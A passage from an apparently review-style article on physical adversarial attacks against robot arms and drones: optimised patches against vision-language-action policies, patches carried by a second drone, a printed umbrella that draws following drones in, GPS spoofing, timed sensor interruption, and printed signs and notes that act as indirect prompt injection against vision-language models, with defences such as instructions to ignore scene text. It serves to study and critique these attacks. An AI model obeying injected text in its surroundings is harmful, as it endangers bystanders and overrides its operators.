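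Nobody could show a working robot 200,000 printed patches, and a company that runs its policy on a server could limit how many images a user sends. The attack is more plausible for someone who has their own copy of the robot and can feed images to its policy in private, even though they can't read the parameters.

The table gives average task failure rates in LIBERO. The "ordinary picture" is the patch before optimisation, and the "pixel query attack" uses Wang's targeted objective with an estimated gradient and the same number of queries.

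| Victim and data used to make the patch | No patch | Ordinary picture | Pixel query attack | DURA, queries only | DURA, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated data | 23.5% | 39.5% | 42.3% | 86.0% | 100% |
| OpenVLA, real recordings | 23.5% | 39.5% | 39.3% | 79.3% | 100% |
| π0-fast | 14.5% | 20.8% | 31.3% | 100% | 100% |

An ordinary picture alone made OpenVLA fail in 39.5% of rollouts. The pixel query attack did about the same, so its 204,800 queries added almost nothing, although it would have seemed moderately successful compared with the no-patch figure. DURA caused far more failures than the ordinary picture on average, but the gap was smaller on LIBERO-Long, where a DURA patch made from real recordings caused 74% failures, compared with 67% for the ordinary picture.

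The picture also disrupted OpenVLA more than Wang and colleagues' random-noise control, which had a 28.3% failure rate. The gap was larger on LIBERO-Object, with 38.0% failures for the picture and 14.8% for the noise. The policy may be more likely to respond to a picture as if it were a real object, although the two patches may also have differed in position. Random noise can understate the effect of putting something recognisable on the table, so a control needs to match the attack patch in size, position and general appearance.

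The appendix to *Hidden in Plain Sight* separately reports how often OpenVLA's action matched the attacker's target, which was to keep the arm still. The action matched at 67.3% of steps under the query attack and 82.0% when the attacker had gradients, compared with 25.0% with no patch. The rate varied between suites, from 48% to 84% under the query attack and from 61% to 99% with gradients.

These figures are better evidence of control than the failure rates, since the share of motionless steps more than doubled. The paper concludes that the optimisation caused the freezing and that inserting a patch did not, but the 25.0% comes from rollouts with no patch. The ordinary picture raised failures by 16 points and may also have made the arm pause more often. Measuring the match rate with that picture in view would show whether it did. Holding still is also the easiest target, so an attacker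 could probably expect less than 67.3% for a chosen movement.

### From an image file to an object

A simple digital attack overwrites the same block of pixels in every frame, but a patch lying on a table changes in appearance during the task.

Perspective makes a square patch appear as an uneven four-sided shape that changes as the camera moves. A camera on the robot's wrist may start far from the patch and end up close above it. When the patch appears half as wide, it covers only a quarter as many pixels, and fine details blend together.

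The arm and the objects on the table also cover parts of the patch. This often happens when the attacker most needs the patch, because the hand has to reach over the table to grasp anything.

Shadows and lamps change the patch's brightness, a printer cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and most cameras adjust exposure and colour automatically. Each of these makes the pixel values differ from the ones the attacker optimised.

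A policy with two cameras receives two views of the patch at once. If the attacker pasted an identical square into both images, they would be optimising the patch for a pair of views that no real object could produce.

Attackers handle these changes by adding simulated versions of them to the average over frames and placements. Suppose one patch produces the target action 95% of the time from the angle used to optimise it, but only 10% of the time from nine other angles. A second patch produces the action 60% of the time from each of the ten angles. A search that used only the first angle would select the first patch, but a search that averaged over all ten would select the second, because its average success rate is 60%, compared with 18.5% for the first.

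Liu and colleagues model the geometry in more detail than most. For each camera, their program calculates where the four corners of the patch would appear and stretches the colours to fit. It then compares distances at every pixel and keeps the original pixel wherever something stands in front of the patch. It applies the same random rotation, brightness and contrast for both cameras because they show the same object. The gradient can pass back through all of these operations to the patch's colours. During the tests, the simulator draws the patch as part of the scene, so an error in the researchers' own geometry would weaken the attack rather than inflate its measured success.

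Averaging prepares the patch only for the changes the attacker included. Liu's random transformations leave out motion blur and printing errors, for example, and Wang and colleagues varied only the patch's rotation and slant. Simulated results can't show how much these omissions matter, so the attacker has to print the patch and test it.

### Two meanings of "physical"

In their tables, Wang and colleagues use "physical" to label the LIBERO results of patches they optimised on real recordings from BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 robot episodes. They ran the rollouts in the simulator, without a printed patch or a real arm.

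*Hidden in Plain Sight* uses the label the same way, so DURA's 79.3% comes from the simulator. It measures whether a patch made for a policy trained on real recordings also disrupts versions fine-tuned for simulated tasks. This is a fair test of transfer between related models, and a demanding one for a query attack, because the attacker queried one version and attacked others. But it doesn't show whether the patch would disrupt a physical robot.

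Lu and colleagues also use the label, and it seems to have affected their reasoning. They attribute the weaker "physical" results partly to real robots smoothing out their movements and compensating mechanically for wrong decisions. That could explain a failure on a real arm, but not the gap in their LIBERO tables, where every victim was simulated. The gap fits better with their other suggestion, that real recordings contain more clutter, blur and distortion, which makes the optimisation harder.

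The visual attacks in *VLA-RISK*, a benchmark submitted anonymously to a 2026 machine learning conference, are also digital changes to images, although its title includes "physical robustness". The benchmark contains 296 scenarios and 3,784 episodes, 1,984 of robot manipulation and 1,800 of driving. The visual attacks add plausible but misleading words about an object, action or position to the scene. They involve no pixel optimisation, so they test a different weakness from the patches described here. The benchmark's best-known figure, an attack success rate of 63.99%, is for altered instructions that ask for something impossible, and is not evidence about patches or visible words.

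### Trials on real robots

Wang and colleagues ran the largest set of real trials among these studies. They used a UR10e arm with a gripper and a single fixed webcam for tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate or turning a pot upright. In 100 trials, the patch from their untargeted action discrepancy attack led to an average task failure rate of just over 43%.

If all 100 trials included the patch, the measured 43% is consistent with a true rate between about 34% and 53%. The researchers considered only tasks that the robot could complete without the patch, which excludes many ordinary failures but not all, since a robot that has succeeded once may fail the next time for unrelated reasons. They do not report trials with a printed but unoptimised patch, so it is unknown how much of the 43% any colourful square would have caused.

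They also saw erratic movements during successful attacks, which they consider dangerous to people nearby. This seems reasonable because the attack pushes the action towards the far end of its range. But the attack was untargeted, so the trials show that a printed patch can disrupt a real arm, not that it can make the arm perform a chosen action.

Other evidence from hardware is more limited. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each with a patch made for a different model, and the robot failed every time. Nine failures in nine trials is consistent with a true failure rate of about 66% or more. They placed the patch in different positions and concluded from the videos that its location did not matter. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' simulations, in which position made a large difference. There were too few real trials to resolve the conflict, and the two studies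 used different patches and models. Liu and colleagues also printed both versions of their patch and report that each disrupted a real robot's tasks.

DURA's demonstration comes closest to control over a chosen action. A Franka arm with one fixed camera had to put a slice of bread in a basket, and did so when no patch was present. The arm stopped when someone brought the printed patch into view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they brought it back. The policy and instruction stayed the same throughout, which is good evidence that the patch caused the pauses. Moving the patch also gives the attacker some control over when the arm stops, which a patch left on a table does not, but someone has to be there to move it.

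*Hidden in Plain Sight* also reports that a printed patch made the arm move forward when it should not have. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts or a success rate for either behaviour, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how reliable it is. A printed but unoptimised picture would again have been a useful control, because the policy might pause simply because it has never seen a hand put a picture on the table. Huang and colleagues' trials, in which a printed patch made the robot pick up the knife 5 times out of 15, remain the better guide to how often an attacker gets a chosen result on hardware.

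## Drones: patches carried in flight and false sensor readings

A multirotor, a drone with several rotors, can push only along its own axis, so it must tilt to move sideways. Its control system therefore works in layers. Perception and position estimation determine where the drone is and what is around it. Guidance computes where it should go next, attitude control sets the tilt needed to get there, and the last layer sets the speed of each motor.

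*Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (Erba, Castellanos and colleagues, 2024) describes how a typical autopilot estimates the drone's state. An inertial measurement unit (IMU) measures acceleration and rotation many times a second. An algorithm called a Kalman filter uses these measurements to predict the drone's position and tilt, then corrects the prediction with readings from slower sensors such as GPS and the barometer. The tilt estimate matters most over short periods. If the drone is tilted by 5 degrees but the filter estimates that it is level, the drone accelerates sideways at about 0.9 m/s² and moves 1.7 m in two seconds.

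The effect of a false input depends on the layer it enters. A patch in front of the camera can change what the drone follows or avoids. A false GPS signal changes the drone's estimated position, and a corrupted IMU reading affects its tilt and can bring it down within seconds. An attacker who overwrites the commands after the policy issues them, as in the threat model of *ASGARD* (2026), does not need an adversarial input.

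An operator can often make a robot arm safe by stopping it, but a multirotor that stops its motors falls. From 50 m, ignoring air resistance, it would hit the ground after about 3 seconds at about 30 m/s. Hovering is the nearest thing to a stop, but a drone needs a correct tilt estimate to hover at all and a correct position estimate to stay in one place. An attack on the sensors can corrupt both estimates. The remaining option is to land, which may cause harm if the drone is above a road or a crowd.

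### A patch carried by another drone

An attacker who mounts a patch on a second drone can move it around the victim's camera image and use its position in the image to choose where the victim flies. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues developed this attack in *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023) against PULP-Frontnet, a published network that runs on a very small drone. The network takes a greyscale image of 160 by 96 pixels and estimates a person's position and orientation relative to the drone. A conventional controller then moves the drone to keep the person in view. If the network estimates that the person is a metre to the left of their true position, the drone moves to follow the false position.

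The attacker picks K false positions and searches for one patch P and a set of placements T₁ to T_K, one for each false position. The loss is

L = average over images x of Σₖ ‖p\*ₖ − f(place(x, P, Tₖ))‖

where p\*ₖ is the k-th false position, f is the network and "place" inserts the patch into the image. Each placement consists of a size and a location. The researchers kept the patch upright, because a multirotor can't hold a sideways tilt without drifting.

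The placing operation is differentiable, so the gradient can be used to adjust the patch's position and size as well as its pixels. Joint optimisation updates the patch and its placement at every step. This can settle on a poor placement, so the researchers also tried a split method, which updates the patch alone and then tests many random placements. A hybrid method optimises the patch and placements together, then fine-tunes the placements. With two false positions, each a metre ahead of the drone and a metre to one side, the hybrid method's loss was 42% lower than joint optimisation's and 4% lower than the split method's. The random restarts made the computation take about 30 times as long.

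The average loss on held-out images was between 0.024 and 0.052 when the search started from a picture of a face, compared with 0.053 from random noise and 0.099 from a white square. The loss formula measures distance in metres, so, taken at face value, these losses put the network's output within a few centimetres of the positions the attacker chose. This is strong control over a network's output on single images, but the images all came from a recorded dataset, the researchers inserted the patches digitally, and no drone flew.

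A single patch worked well for up to about four false positions. Positions far above or below the camera, or on one side, were harder to reach because the network's training images showed few people there. As with the robot arms, the attack best produced outputs that the network had already learned in ordinary training.

### The kidnapping flights

A follow-up paper put the attack into the air. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023), in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, allowed the attacking drone to carry several patches on different sides and turn to show the one it needed. For each false position, the loss now averages over the M patches and gives more weight to those that already work well:

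E(Lₖ) = Σₘ wₘₖ · Lₘₖ, with wₘₖ proportional to exp(−Lₘₖ)

Here Lₘₖ is the error when patch m aims at position k. The weighting lets each patch specialise. With ten false positions, three patches gave much lower errors than one, and five gave only slightly lower errors than three.

The small drone runs a quantised version of the network, which replaces the original weights with whole numbers to save memory and computation. With the split method, patches optimised on the original network had an average loss of 0.192 on the quantised one, against 0.048 for patches optimised on the quantised network itself. With joint optimisation, the losses were close (0.052 and 0.046). Depending on the search method, knowing the published weights may therefore not be enough to attack a drone that runs a quantised copy.

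During the attack, a program repeatedly predicts where the victim would fly in response to each false position and selects the position that would bring the victim closest to the attacker's chosen path. It then calculates where the attacking drone must be for the patch to appear at the right size and place in the victim's camera. The attack requires the network's parameters, the camera's calibration, the rule that turns the network's estimate into a movement, and the victim's current position and orientation.

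The attacker's path for the real flights was a smooth curve that moved up to 0.5 m to either side, with height and distance fixed. The table gives the victim's average distance from that path.

| Who was in the flight space with the victim | Average distance from the attacker's path |
|---|---|
| A person only | 0.57 m |
| The attacking drone only | 0.47 m |
| A person and the attacking drone | 0.34 m |

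The errors are large compared with the chosen path, although Hanfeld and colleagues describe the result as forcing the victim onto it. A drone that hovered at the midpoint would never have been more than 0.5 m off, and its average error would have been about 0.32 m if the curve was roughly a sine wave. The lowest error was also partly due to luck, because the person who drew the victim away from the attacking drone in the second half of that flight happened to walk a route that brought the victim nearer to the attacker's chosen path.

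The flights show that the patch could distract the drone from the person it was following. None of them used an unoptimised patch as a control, so it is unclear how much the optimised pattern contributed. The researchers attribute the high errors to air drag, which prevented the attacking drone from moving quickly with its patches. A faster carrier might have done better, but it would need to keep a precise position in front of a moving camera.

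### Drawing a drone towards the person it follows

Many consumer drones can follow a person by keeping a box around them in the camera image. If the box shrinks, as it does when the person moves away, the controller flies the drone closer. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used this rule to pull drones towards a person holding an umbrella printed with an adversarial pattern. The pattern makes the tracking network draw its box around a small part of the umbrella.

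The size of an object in an image is inversely proportional to its distance. The drone therefore stops approaching at the distance

d = λ · r · d₀

where d₀ is the original distance, λ is the umbrella's size divided by the person's, and r is the fraction of the umbrella that the box spans. If the umbrella is half the person's height and the box spans half the umbrella, a drone that started 12 m away stops at 3 m. To bring it within 0.5 m, the box must shrink to about a twelfth of the umbrella.

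A pattern that holds r constant therefore stops working before the drone arrives. Xie and colleagues simulated the approach during optimisation and set a smaller box for each shorter distance, so that the pattern kept drawing the drone in.

In tests where the researchers knew the tracker's parameters, an operator carried the drone forward by hand until the box returned to its original size. Each pattern had seven trials, from starting distances of 6 to 12 m. Against two trackers, the patterns optimised for a continuing approach brought the drone within 0.5 m every time, while the ordinary patterns never did. They also report success rates of 100% for bringing the drone within 9 m, but some trials started closer than that. Carrying the drone by hand tests the tracker and the distance rule, but leaves out momentum, vibration and the drone's reaction to an abrupt change.

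The researchers then flew three commercial drones ten times each, without access to the drones' trackers. Only one of the printed patterns worked. One drone, which started 12 m away, came within 9 m in six flights and within 6 m in three, but never within 0.5 m. The other two, light drones that normally follow at about 2 m, came within 0.5 m in six and eight flights. Recordings from one controller's screen showed the box shrinking onto part of the umbrella, which supports the explanation. The main results include no flights with a plain umbrella, so they don't show how often the drones would have approached one.

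The pattern that worked on the commercial drones had not been optimised for a continuing approach. Patterns without this optimisation also transferred better between open-source trackers, scoring 13.1% on the researchers' success measure, compared with 4.0% for patterns with it. The optimisation gave the most control over a known tracker but seems to have made the attack less useful against an unknown one.

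This attack can shorten the distance that the controller already tries to correct, but it can't send the drone to an arbitrary place. The people with a motive to use it also differ from those in the robot-arm examples. Xie and colleagues note that someone followed by a stalker's drone might want to capture it, while a criminal might want to capture a police drone. They disclosed the weakness to the manufacturers before publication.

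### False positions

A drone told to hold its position is the simplest example of how a false sensor reading causes movement. The controller compares the drone's estimated position with its target position and flies the drone to remove the difference. If false readings make the estimate drift east at 1 m/s while the drone is still, the controller flies the drone west at 1 m/s.

In one dimension, let p be the true position, b the false displacement and p₀ the hold point. A simple controller sets the velocity to

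v = −k · (p + b − p₀)

When b grows by 1 m every second, the drone's velocity settles at −1 m/s. With k = 0.5 per second, the estimated position stays 2 m east of the hold point. After 30 seconds, the drone is actually 28 m west of the hold point, but an operator who sees only the estimate would think it was hovering almost in place.

The controller has done what it should do if the wind were carrying the drone east. An attacker can therefore move the drone one way by making its estimated position move the other way. Because this response is predictable, the attacker needs no gradients, and the drone needs no learned component. In 2014, Kerns and colleagues published experiments in capturing a drone with counterfeit GPS signals that relied on this principle. However, Erba and colleagues cite 2022 experiments by Sathaye and colleagues, who found that controlling a drone after taking over its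 GPS is difficult and requires adjusting the false signal in real time.

*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) describes how PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, checks the measurements it receives. Its Kalman filter compares each measurement with a prediction and rejects the measurement if the gap exceeds a limit. The autopilot can treat repeated rejections as a sign of a fault or an attack. The limit has to allow for errors in genuine GPS readings, so a false position that drifts slowly may stay within it. The check therefore restricts how fast an attacker can move the position estimate, which gives an operator more time to notice.

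### Policies that fly the drone directly

In the attacks described so far, a conventional controller turned the estimate into movement. A learned policy can replace several layers. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes a network trained by reinforcement learning that maps a drone's state directly to motor commands. The network recovered a drone that someone had thrown upside down at 5 m/s, and took 7 microseconds to compute each command.

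Camera-based policies now also fly real drones. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026), the drone receives a photograph taken from its destination and must fly to where its camera shows the same view. It succeeded in 84% of tests with 25 pairs of start and goal views in a real indoor arena, without any training there. In successful flights it stopped 12 cm from the goal on average, even though the radio link lost 31% of the video frames. Tolerance of random losses is only weak evidence of resistance to an attacker, who would choose the content and timing of the disturbance.

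Jung and colleagues studied a learned policy that avoids obstacles on the way to a destination. Its network processes a depth image, which records how far away things are, combines the result with the distance and direction to the destination, and outputs a velocity. The distance and direction come from the drone's estimated position, so a false position changes both.

Jung and colleagues' attack searches directly for a false position that produces a chosen action. The attacker calculates the velocity the policy would output for each candidate position, given the current depth image, then transmits one that makes the drone fly into the obstacle. A position has so few dimensions that the attacker can try the candidates one by one, without gradients. Jung and colleagues report that the attack was possible both with unrestricted false positions and within the range that PX4's filter accepts.

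The attack works because the network combines the destination and the obstacle in one calculation, and nothing guarantees that the obstacle takes priority. But the attacker has to know the policy and the depth image. Jung and colleagues assume that the attacker could estimate the image from the drone's position and direction. That seems reasonable beside a large building but doubtful among trees, where a small error in position or direction could make the estimated image wrong.

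*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) studies a similar deception, in which the false position makes obstacles seem farther away than they are. The drones still reached their destinations, but the attack changed their routes and the distance they kept from obstacles. This danger would not show up in task failure rates, which often overstate an attacker's control over robot arms.

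Attacks that use gradients need a copy of the policy. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) suggests that an attacker could train a model to imitate the policy, using the positions and velocities that aircraft broadcast without encryption. This is plausible for a policy that uses only this data, since an observer would see both its inputs and its behaviour. A camera-based policy would be harder to copy, because the broadcasts don't include what the camera saw.

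Researchers have also begun to train controllers to withstand false sensor readings, as in *ARMOR* (2025). None of the attacks discussed here made a policy that controls flight directly from camera images perform a chosen manoeuvre on a real drone. The physical demonstrations targeted networks that locate a person and pass that location to a conventional controller.

### Interrupting a sensor at chosen moments

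Erba and colleagues studied an attacker who can only interrupt real sensor readings, not choose false ones. Sensor chips accept configuration commands over wiring without authentication, so a malicious component on that wiring can switch a sensor into a mode where it stops updating. On a laboratory bench, the researchers also used radio interference to change a configuration message.

Depending on the chip, the autopilot may then receive nothing, a constant default value, noise, or the last genuine reading repeated. A repeated reading can steer the drone. For example, if the reading freezes when the drone has tilted slightly to correct for a gust, the controller keeps correcting a tilt that may no longer exist, and the drone moves off in a direction that depends on when the freeze began.

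The researchers measured the effects by interrupting the IMU for one second during simulated flights at a height of 50 m, with 11 flights for each kind of faulty data. The autopilot was ArduPilot, another open-source system, which starts an automatic landing if its estimates and measurements disagree strongly for more than a second.

| Data the autopilot received | Automatic landing triggered | Landed safely | Crashed | Completed the flight |
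|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reading repeated | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant default value | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Random noise | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

When the autopilot received the constant value, it detected the problem after 1.2 seconds on average, close to the fastest its rule allows. Every drone still crashed, so detection was no use without a way to regain control. When the autopilot received nothing, it had no measurement to compare with its estimate, so the check never triggered.

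Repeated readings had very different effects between flights, depending on which reading the sensor repeated. In one horizontal direction, the drone strayed by as little as 0.5 m in one flight and by 34 m in another. The attack is therefore unreliable for someone who interrupts the sensor at random, but a well-timed interruption could select a direction.

Erba and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find the timing. At each step, the attacking network decides only whether to interrupt the IMU. It earns a reward for bringing the drone closer to a goal point and a large one for bringing it within a metre. It loses reward if the drone flips, stays on its planned route or triggers the automatic landing. The researchers moved the goal at the start of each practice flight so that the network would learn to send the drone to different places.

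The attacker faces the same decision problem as in the work on simulated robots, but can only choose whether to turn the attack on or off. In 2020, researchers had already trained an adversary to divert a controller to a different goal, although Erba and colleagues call their work the first to use reinforcement learning to control a victim. Their new finding is that such a crude intervention may be enough. The victim is also a conventional autopilot, so the attack doesn't depend on any weakness of learned policies.

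The results are sample flights in which the drone leaves a straight route to the left or right, as the attacker intended, without triggering the landing. The researchers don't report the average distance from the goal or the share of flights that reached it. The flights support the claim that an attacker can use timing to choose a side, but not yet that the attacker can bring a drone to a chosen point. The attacking network also received the drone's exact position, orientation, velocity and motor speeds at every step. Someone on the ground could estimate some of these, but probably not the motor speeds. In separate hardware tests, the researchers suspended sensors on flight controllers lying on a table and made one small drone crash, but they did not steer a real drone.

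*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) tests how much such an attacker needs to observe. Its network also learns when to interrupt feedback, for a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. The attack caused failure in every test, even when the network received noisy readings or positions without velocities. Interruptions at regular intervals also caused failure every time, but the learned attack needed less jamming, 0.47 to 0.68 seconds compared with 0.92. The attack only had to make the drone fail, which is much easier than steering it to a chosen place, so steering may still require the better information.

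### Knowledge and precision

The attacks differ in how much the attacker must know and in what the experiments measured.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | How closely the attacker steered the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Patches on a second drone (Hanfeld and colleagues) | Network parameters, camera calibration, the follow rule, the victim's position | 0.47 m from the path on average, in real flights without a person |
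| Printed umbrella (Xie and colleagues) | The tracker's parameters, or a similar tracker | Towards the umbrella only; distances varied between drones |
| False position against a learned policy (Jung and colleagues) | The policy, the destination and the depth image | Aimed at a collision, not a chosen place |
| Timed sensor interruptions (Erba and colleagues) | A copy of the hardware, and the drone's full state during the flight | To the intended side in sample simulations |

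A false position signal should give an attacker the most precise control over a drone in position hold, because when the position estimate shifts, the controller moves the drone the same distance in the opposite direction. The attacker needs to know little about the software but has to track the drone's true position and keep the signal convincing. An attacker using a patch needs the network's parameters, and the drone responds less regularly. Only Hanfeld and colleagues measured how far the drone was from a path the attacker had chosen, and their drone was no closer to it than one that stayed in the middle would have been.

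All of these methods except the umbrella also require the attacker to react during the flight. With the umbrella, the drone's own distance control completes the approach, but the attacker cannot choose the destination. Written signs, which can redirect some drones that interpret text around them, also leave the movement to the drone's own planning.

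## Written signs and altered images

Some robots and drones use a general-purpose vision-language model such as GPT-4o to make decisions. The model receives camera images and an instruction, and outputs text. A drone's model might name the roof to land on, and a conventional flight controller then flies the drone there. An attacker can try to influence the model by writing the decision they want on a sign.

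A written sign can change what a robot does because models like OpenVLA process the camera image and the operator's instruction together. Developers train these models to follow written instructions and to read text in images, since a robot may need to read a label or a street sign. The model has to use context to tell whether a sentence came from its operator or from a piece of paper, and it can get this wrong. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which text in the material a model processes takes effect as if it were an instruction.

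An attacker who uses a written sign can state the target action in words and, unlike one who optimises a patch, needs no gradient. But the sign only affects the model's decision. Other components turn that decision into movement, so the attacker can only obtain actions that those components offer. For example, if a model only chooses among three baskets, no sign can make it swing the arm at someone's head.

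### How CHAI searches for a sign

A plain instruction on a sign doesn't always work. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a driving model did not follow a sign but followed the same text in different colours. Their query attack therefore searches for the text and its appearance together. The attacker also knows the model's task and standing instructions.

Let p be those instructions, I₁ to Iₙ a set of images of the scene, and g the operation that adds a sign with text and appearance π. The search tries to maximise

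Σᵢ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = y\*]

where f is the model, y\* is the answer the attacker wants, and the bracket counts 1 when the two match. One sign has to work on many images, as with a patch that has to work on many frames.

In the first stage, a second language model proposes short phrases, and a program tests each one on the images, using a simple design. The language model uses the results to propose more phrases, and the process produces a short list. In the second stage, the program combines these phrases with different colours, keeps the most successful combinations, and makes similar ones more likely in the next round. According to the UC Santa Cruz press release *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, the first stage matters more, but the second can still determine whether a sign works, for reasons the researchers don't yet understand. Using the gradients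 of an open model did not significantly improve the results.

Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, an open-weights model, on three tasks. In the landing task, a drone chooses between an empty roof and a crowded one in simulated aerial images, and the attacker wants it to choose the crowded one. In the tracking task, a drone searches for a police car, and the attacker wants it to select a decoy. The driving task uses real road photographs from six cameras, and the attacker wants the model to choose an unsafe action, such as driving on while pedestrians are crossing.

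The table gives the share of images on which the model returned the attacker's answer. SceneTAP is an earlier method that designs a separate sign for each image. The last column covers images that were not used to design the sign.

| Task and model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
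| Driving, GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Landing, InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Tracking, InternVL | 14.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |
| Driving, InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |

Press reports give success rates of 68.1% for landing, 95.5% for tracking and 81.8% for driving. These match the table, but apply only to GPT-4o and to the images the researchers used to design the signs. The paper's introduction gives a different figure for landing, 72.8%. Conference slides by Burbano and colleagues (2026), also titled *CHAI*, give 91.0% for tracking on new images and a highest success rate of 92%, so the 95.5% figure may be out of date.

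These are target match rates, but in the landing task a model picking a roof at random would choose the crowded one half the time. InternVL's 52.2% on new images is barely above that, so the signs may have disrupted the model's choice more than they directed it. On the driving task, CHAI's advantage over SceneTAP against InternVL is also small compared with the reported uncertainty of about ±13 points.

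Signs designed for a single landing image worked on 84.4% of the images they were made for, but only 48.4% of new images. An attacker who can't predict the camera's exact view therefore does better with a sign designed for many views.

The signs in the published examples can mislead a model in different ways. The driving signs give commands, while the landing sign makes a false claim about the roof and the tracking sign mislabels a car. A model that ignored every command in its surroundings could still be misled by a false label.

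Burbano and colleagues also tested an optimised patch on the landing task, using full access to the parameters of a third model, LLaVA-1.6. A patch covering 5.5% of the image succeeded in 10% of cases, and one covering 64% succeeded in 40%. They conclude that patches work poorly against such systems, partly because the model reasons in steps before it answers. The comparison with CHAI is uneven because CHAI's landing results come from other models and the patch search targeted only the final answer. Huang and colleagues' patches worked much better when the search also targeted the model's plan.

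### From still images to moving vehicles

All the results in the table come from still images. To test a complete flight, Burbano and colleagues simulated a drone that had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. With a sign on the debris-covered roof, it went there in 92% of runs, even though its view changed throughout the flight. Every run followed the same route to the same two roofs, so the test doesn't show how much the result depends on the scene.

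The physical test used a small robot car with another robot car blocking its way. The researchers photographed the scene in different positions and lighting, with no sign or with a printed sign on or beside the obstacle, and counted the models' answers. GPT-4o's answer was to drive on in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with it to the side. For InternVL, the figures were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. The test did not measure how often the car would actually collide with the obstacle. It also did not measure the effect of a harmless sign, although that seems unlikely to explain a rise from 4.3% to 87.8%.

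In one example, GPT-4o described the obstacle and warned that moving forward could cause a collision, but still chose to move forward because of the sign.

Readable signs also seem to keep working well when viewing conditions change. In simulated rain, the landing and tracking signs succeeded on 62.5% to 80.1% of new images. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English worked in individual examples, so bystanders may not understand a sign that works on the model.

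### Printed notes on a worktable

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, tested simpler notes without optimising their text or appearance. At the Singapore University of Technology and Design, they took overhead photographs of a robot arm's worktable that held plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. They gave a model the photograph and a sorting instruction, and it output an object, a basket and a list of steps, but the arm never moved.

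The researchers tested three models with 20 misleading notes and one harmless note, three table layouts and three versions of the instruction. This gave 567 distinct combinations, each repeated ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. The repeats add limited information because the researchers set the models to vary their answers as little as possible. An attack counted as successful if the model made the choice the note was meant to cause.

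The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weights model from Alibaba. The harmless note never produced an attacker's target, which is good evidence that the content of the notes caused the errors. Most of the patch experiments lacked such a control.

Success rates varied widely with the type of note. Notes that claimed to come from the system, an operator or a safety authority succeeded in about 72% of trials with GPT-4o, 70% with Gemini and 11% with Qwen. Notes that simply contradicted the instruction succeeded in about 29%, 35% and 7%, respectively. Notes that resembled ordinary workplace labels never succeeded. The overall rates therefore depend on the mix of notes the researchers chose.

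When the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule instead of giving the shortest instruction, the attack success rate rose from 19.2% to 31.8% for GPT-4o and from 21.3% to 41.2% for Gemini. Notes that proposed a different rule worked only when the operator had spelled out the whole rule. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that stating a rule gives the note something to overwrite. There were only five notes of each type, though, so one unusually effective note could account for 20 percentage points.

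In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, which shows that the text was visible to the model. The researchers conclude that the models followed the notes "consciously", but the evidence does not establish this. The required answer format put the explanation after the choice, and a model can give a reason that did not determine its choice.

The researchers say Qwen resisted the attack because it paid little attention to text in the scene, not because it was better at judging which instructions to follow. Their figures only partly support this. Qwen rejected the note in its explanations in 20.2% of the trials where the attack failed, or about 345 trials, and obeyed a note in about 90. It therefore rejected roughly four in five of the notes it mentioned, compared with about two in five for Gemini and one in four for GPT-4o. Qwen often didn't mention the note,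 but it also seems to have been better at rejecting the ones it did mention.

### Deciding which text to obey

Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences against all 20 misleading notes. The first adds a standing instruction to ignore text in the scene. The second sends the image, the original instruction and the proposed plan to the same model in a new conversation and asks it to check the plan. The third detects text in the image and covers it before the image reaches the model. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded.

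| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second call to check the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering the text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Even when GPT-4o was instructed to ignore text, two of the notes still worked every time the operator had spelled out the sorting rule. The note can also influence the model that checks the plan, because that model receives the same image. Channel 24's *Инженеры смогли обмануть робота так, чтобы тот отрезал пальцы пользователя* (2026) describes PROTEA, which also uses a language model to check a robot's plan step by step.

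Covering the text blocked every attack, but this defence works only if the detector finds the text. The notes were printed and always lay in the same place, and the researchers did not design any to get past the defences. The defences would therefore probably do worse against an attacker who knew about them.

None of the defences reduced performance on the sorting task, which never required the model to read anything. But a robot that fetches medicine may need to read the label, and a car has to obey stop signs. In their slides, Burbano and colleagues argue that the hard part is telling which signs are legitimate, especially since some signs move. The most successful notes in the Singapore study imitated safety or operator notices that a workplace might really post, so a robot that ignored all such notices could also cause harm.

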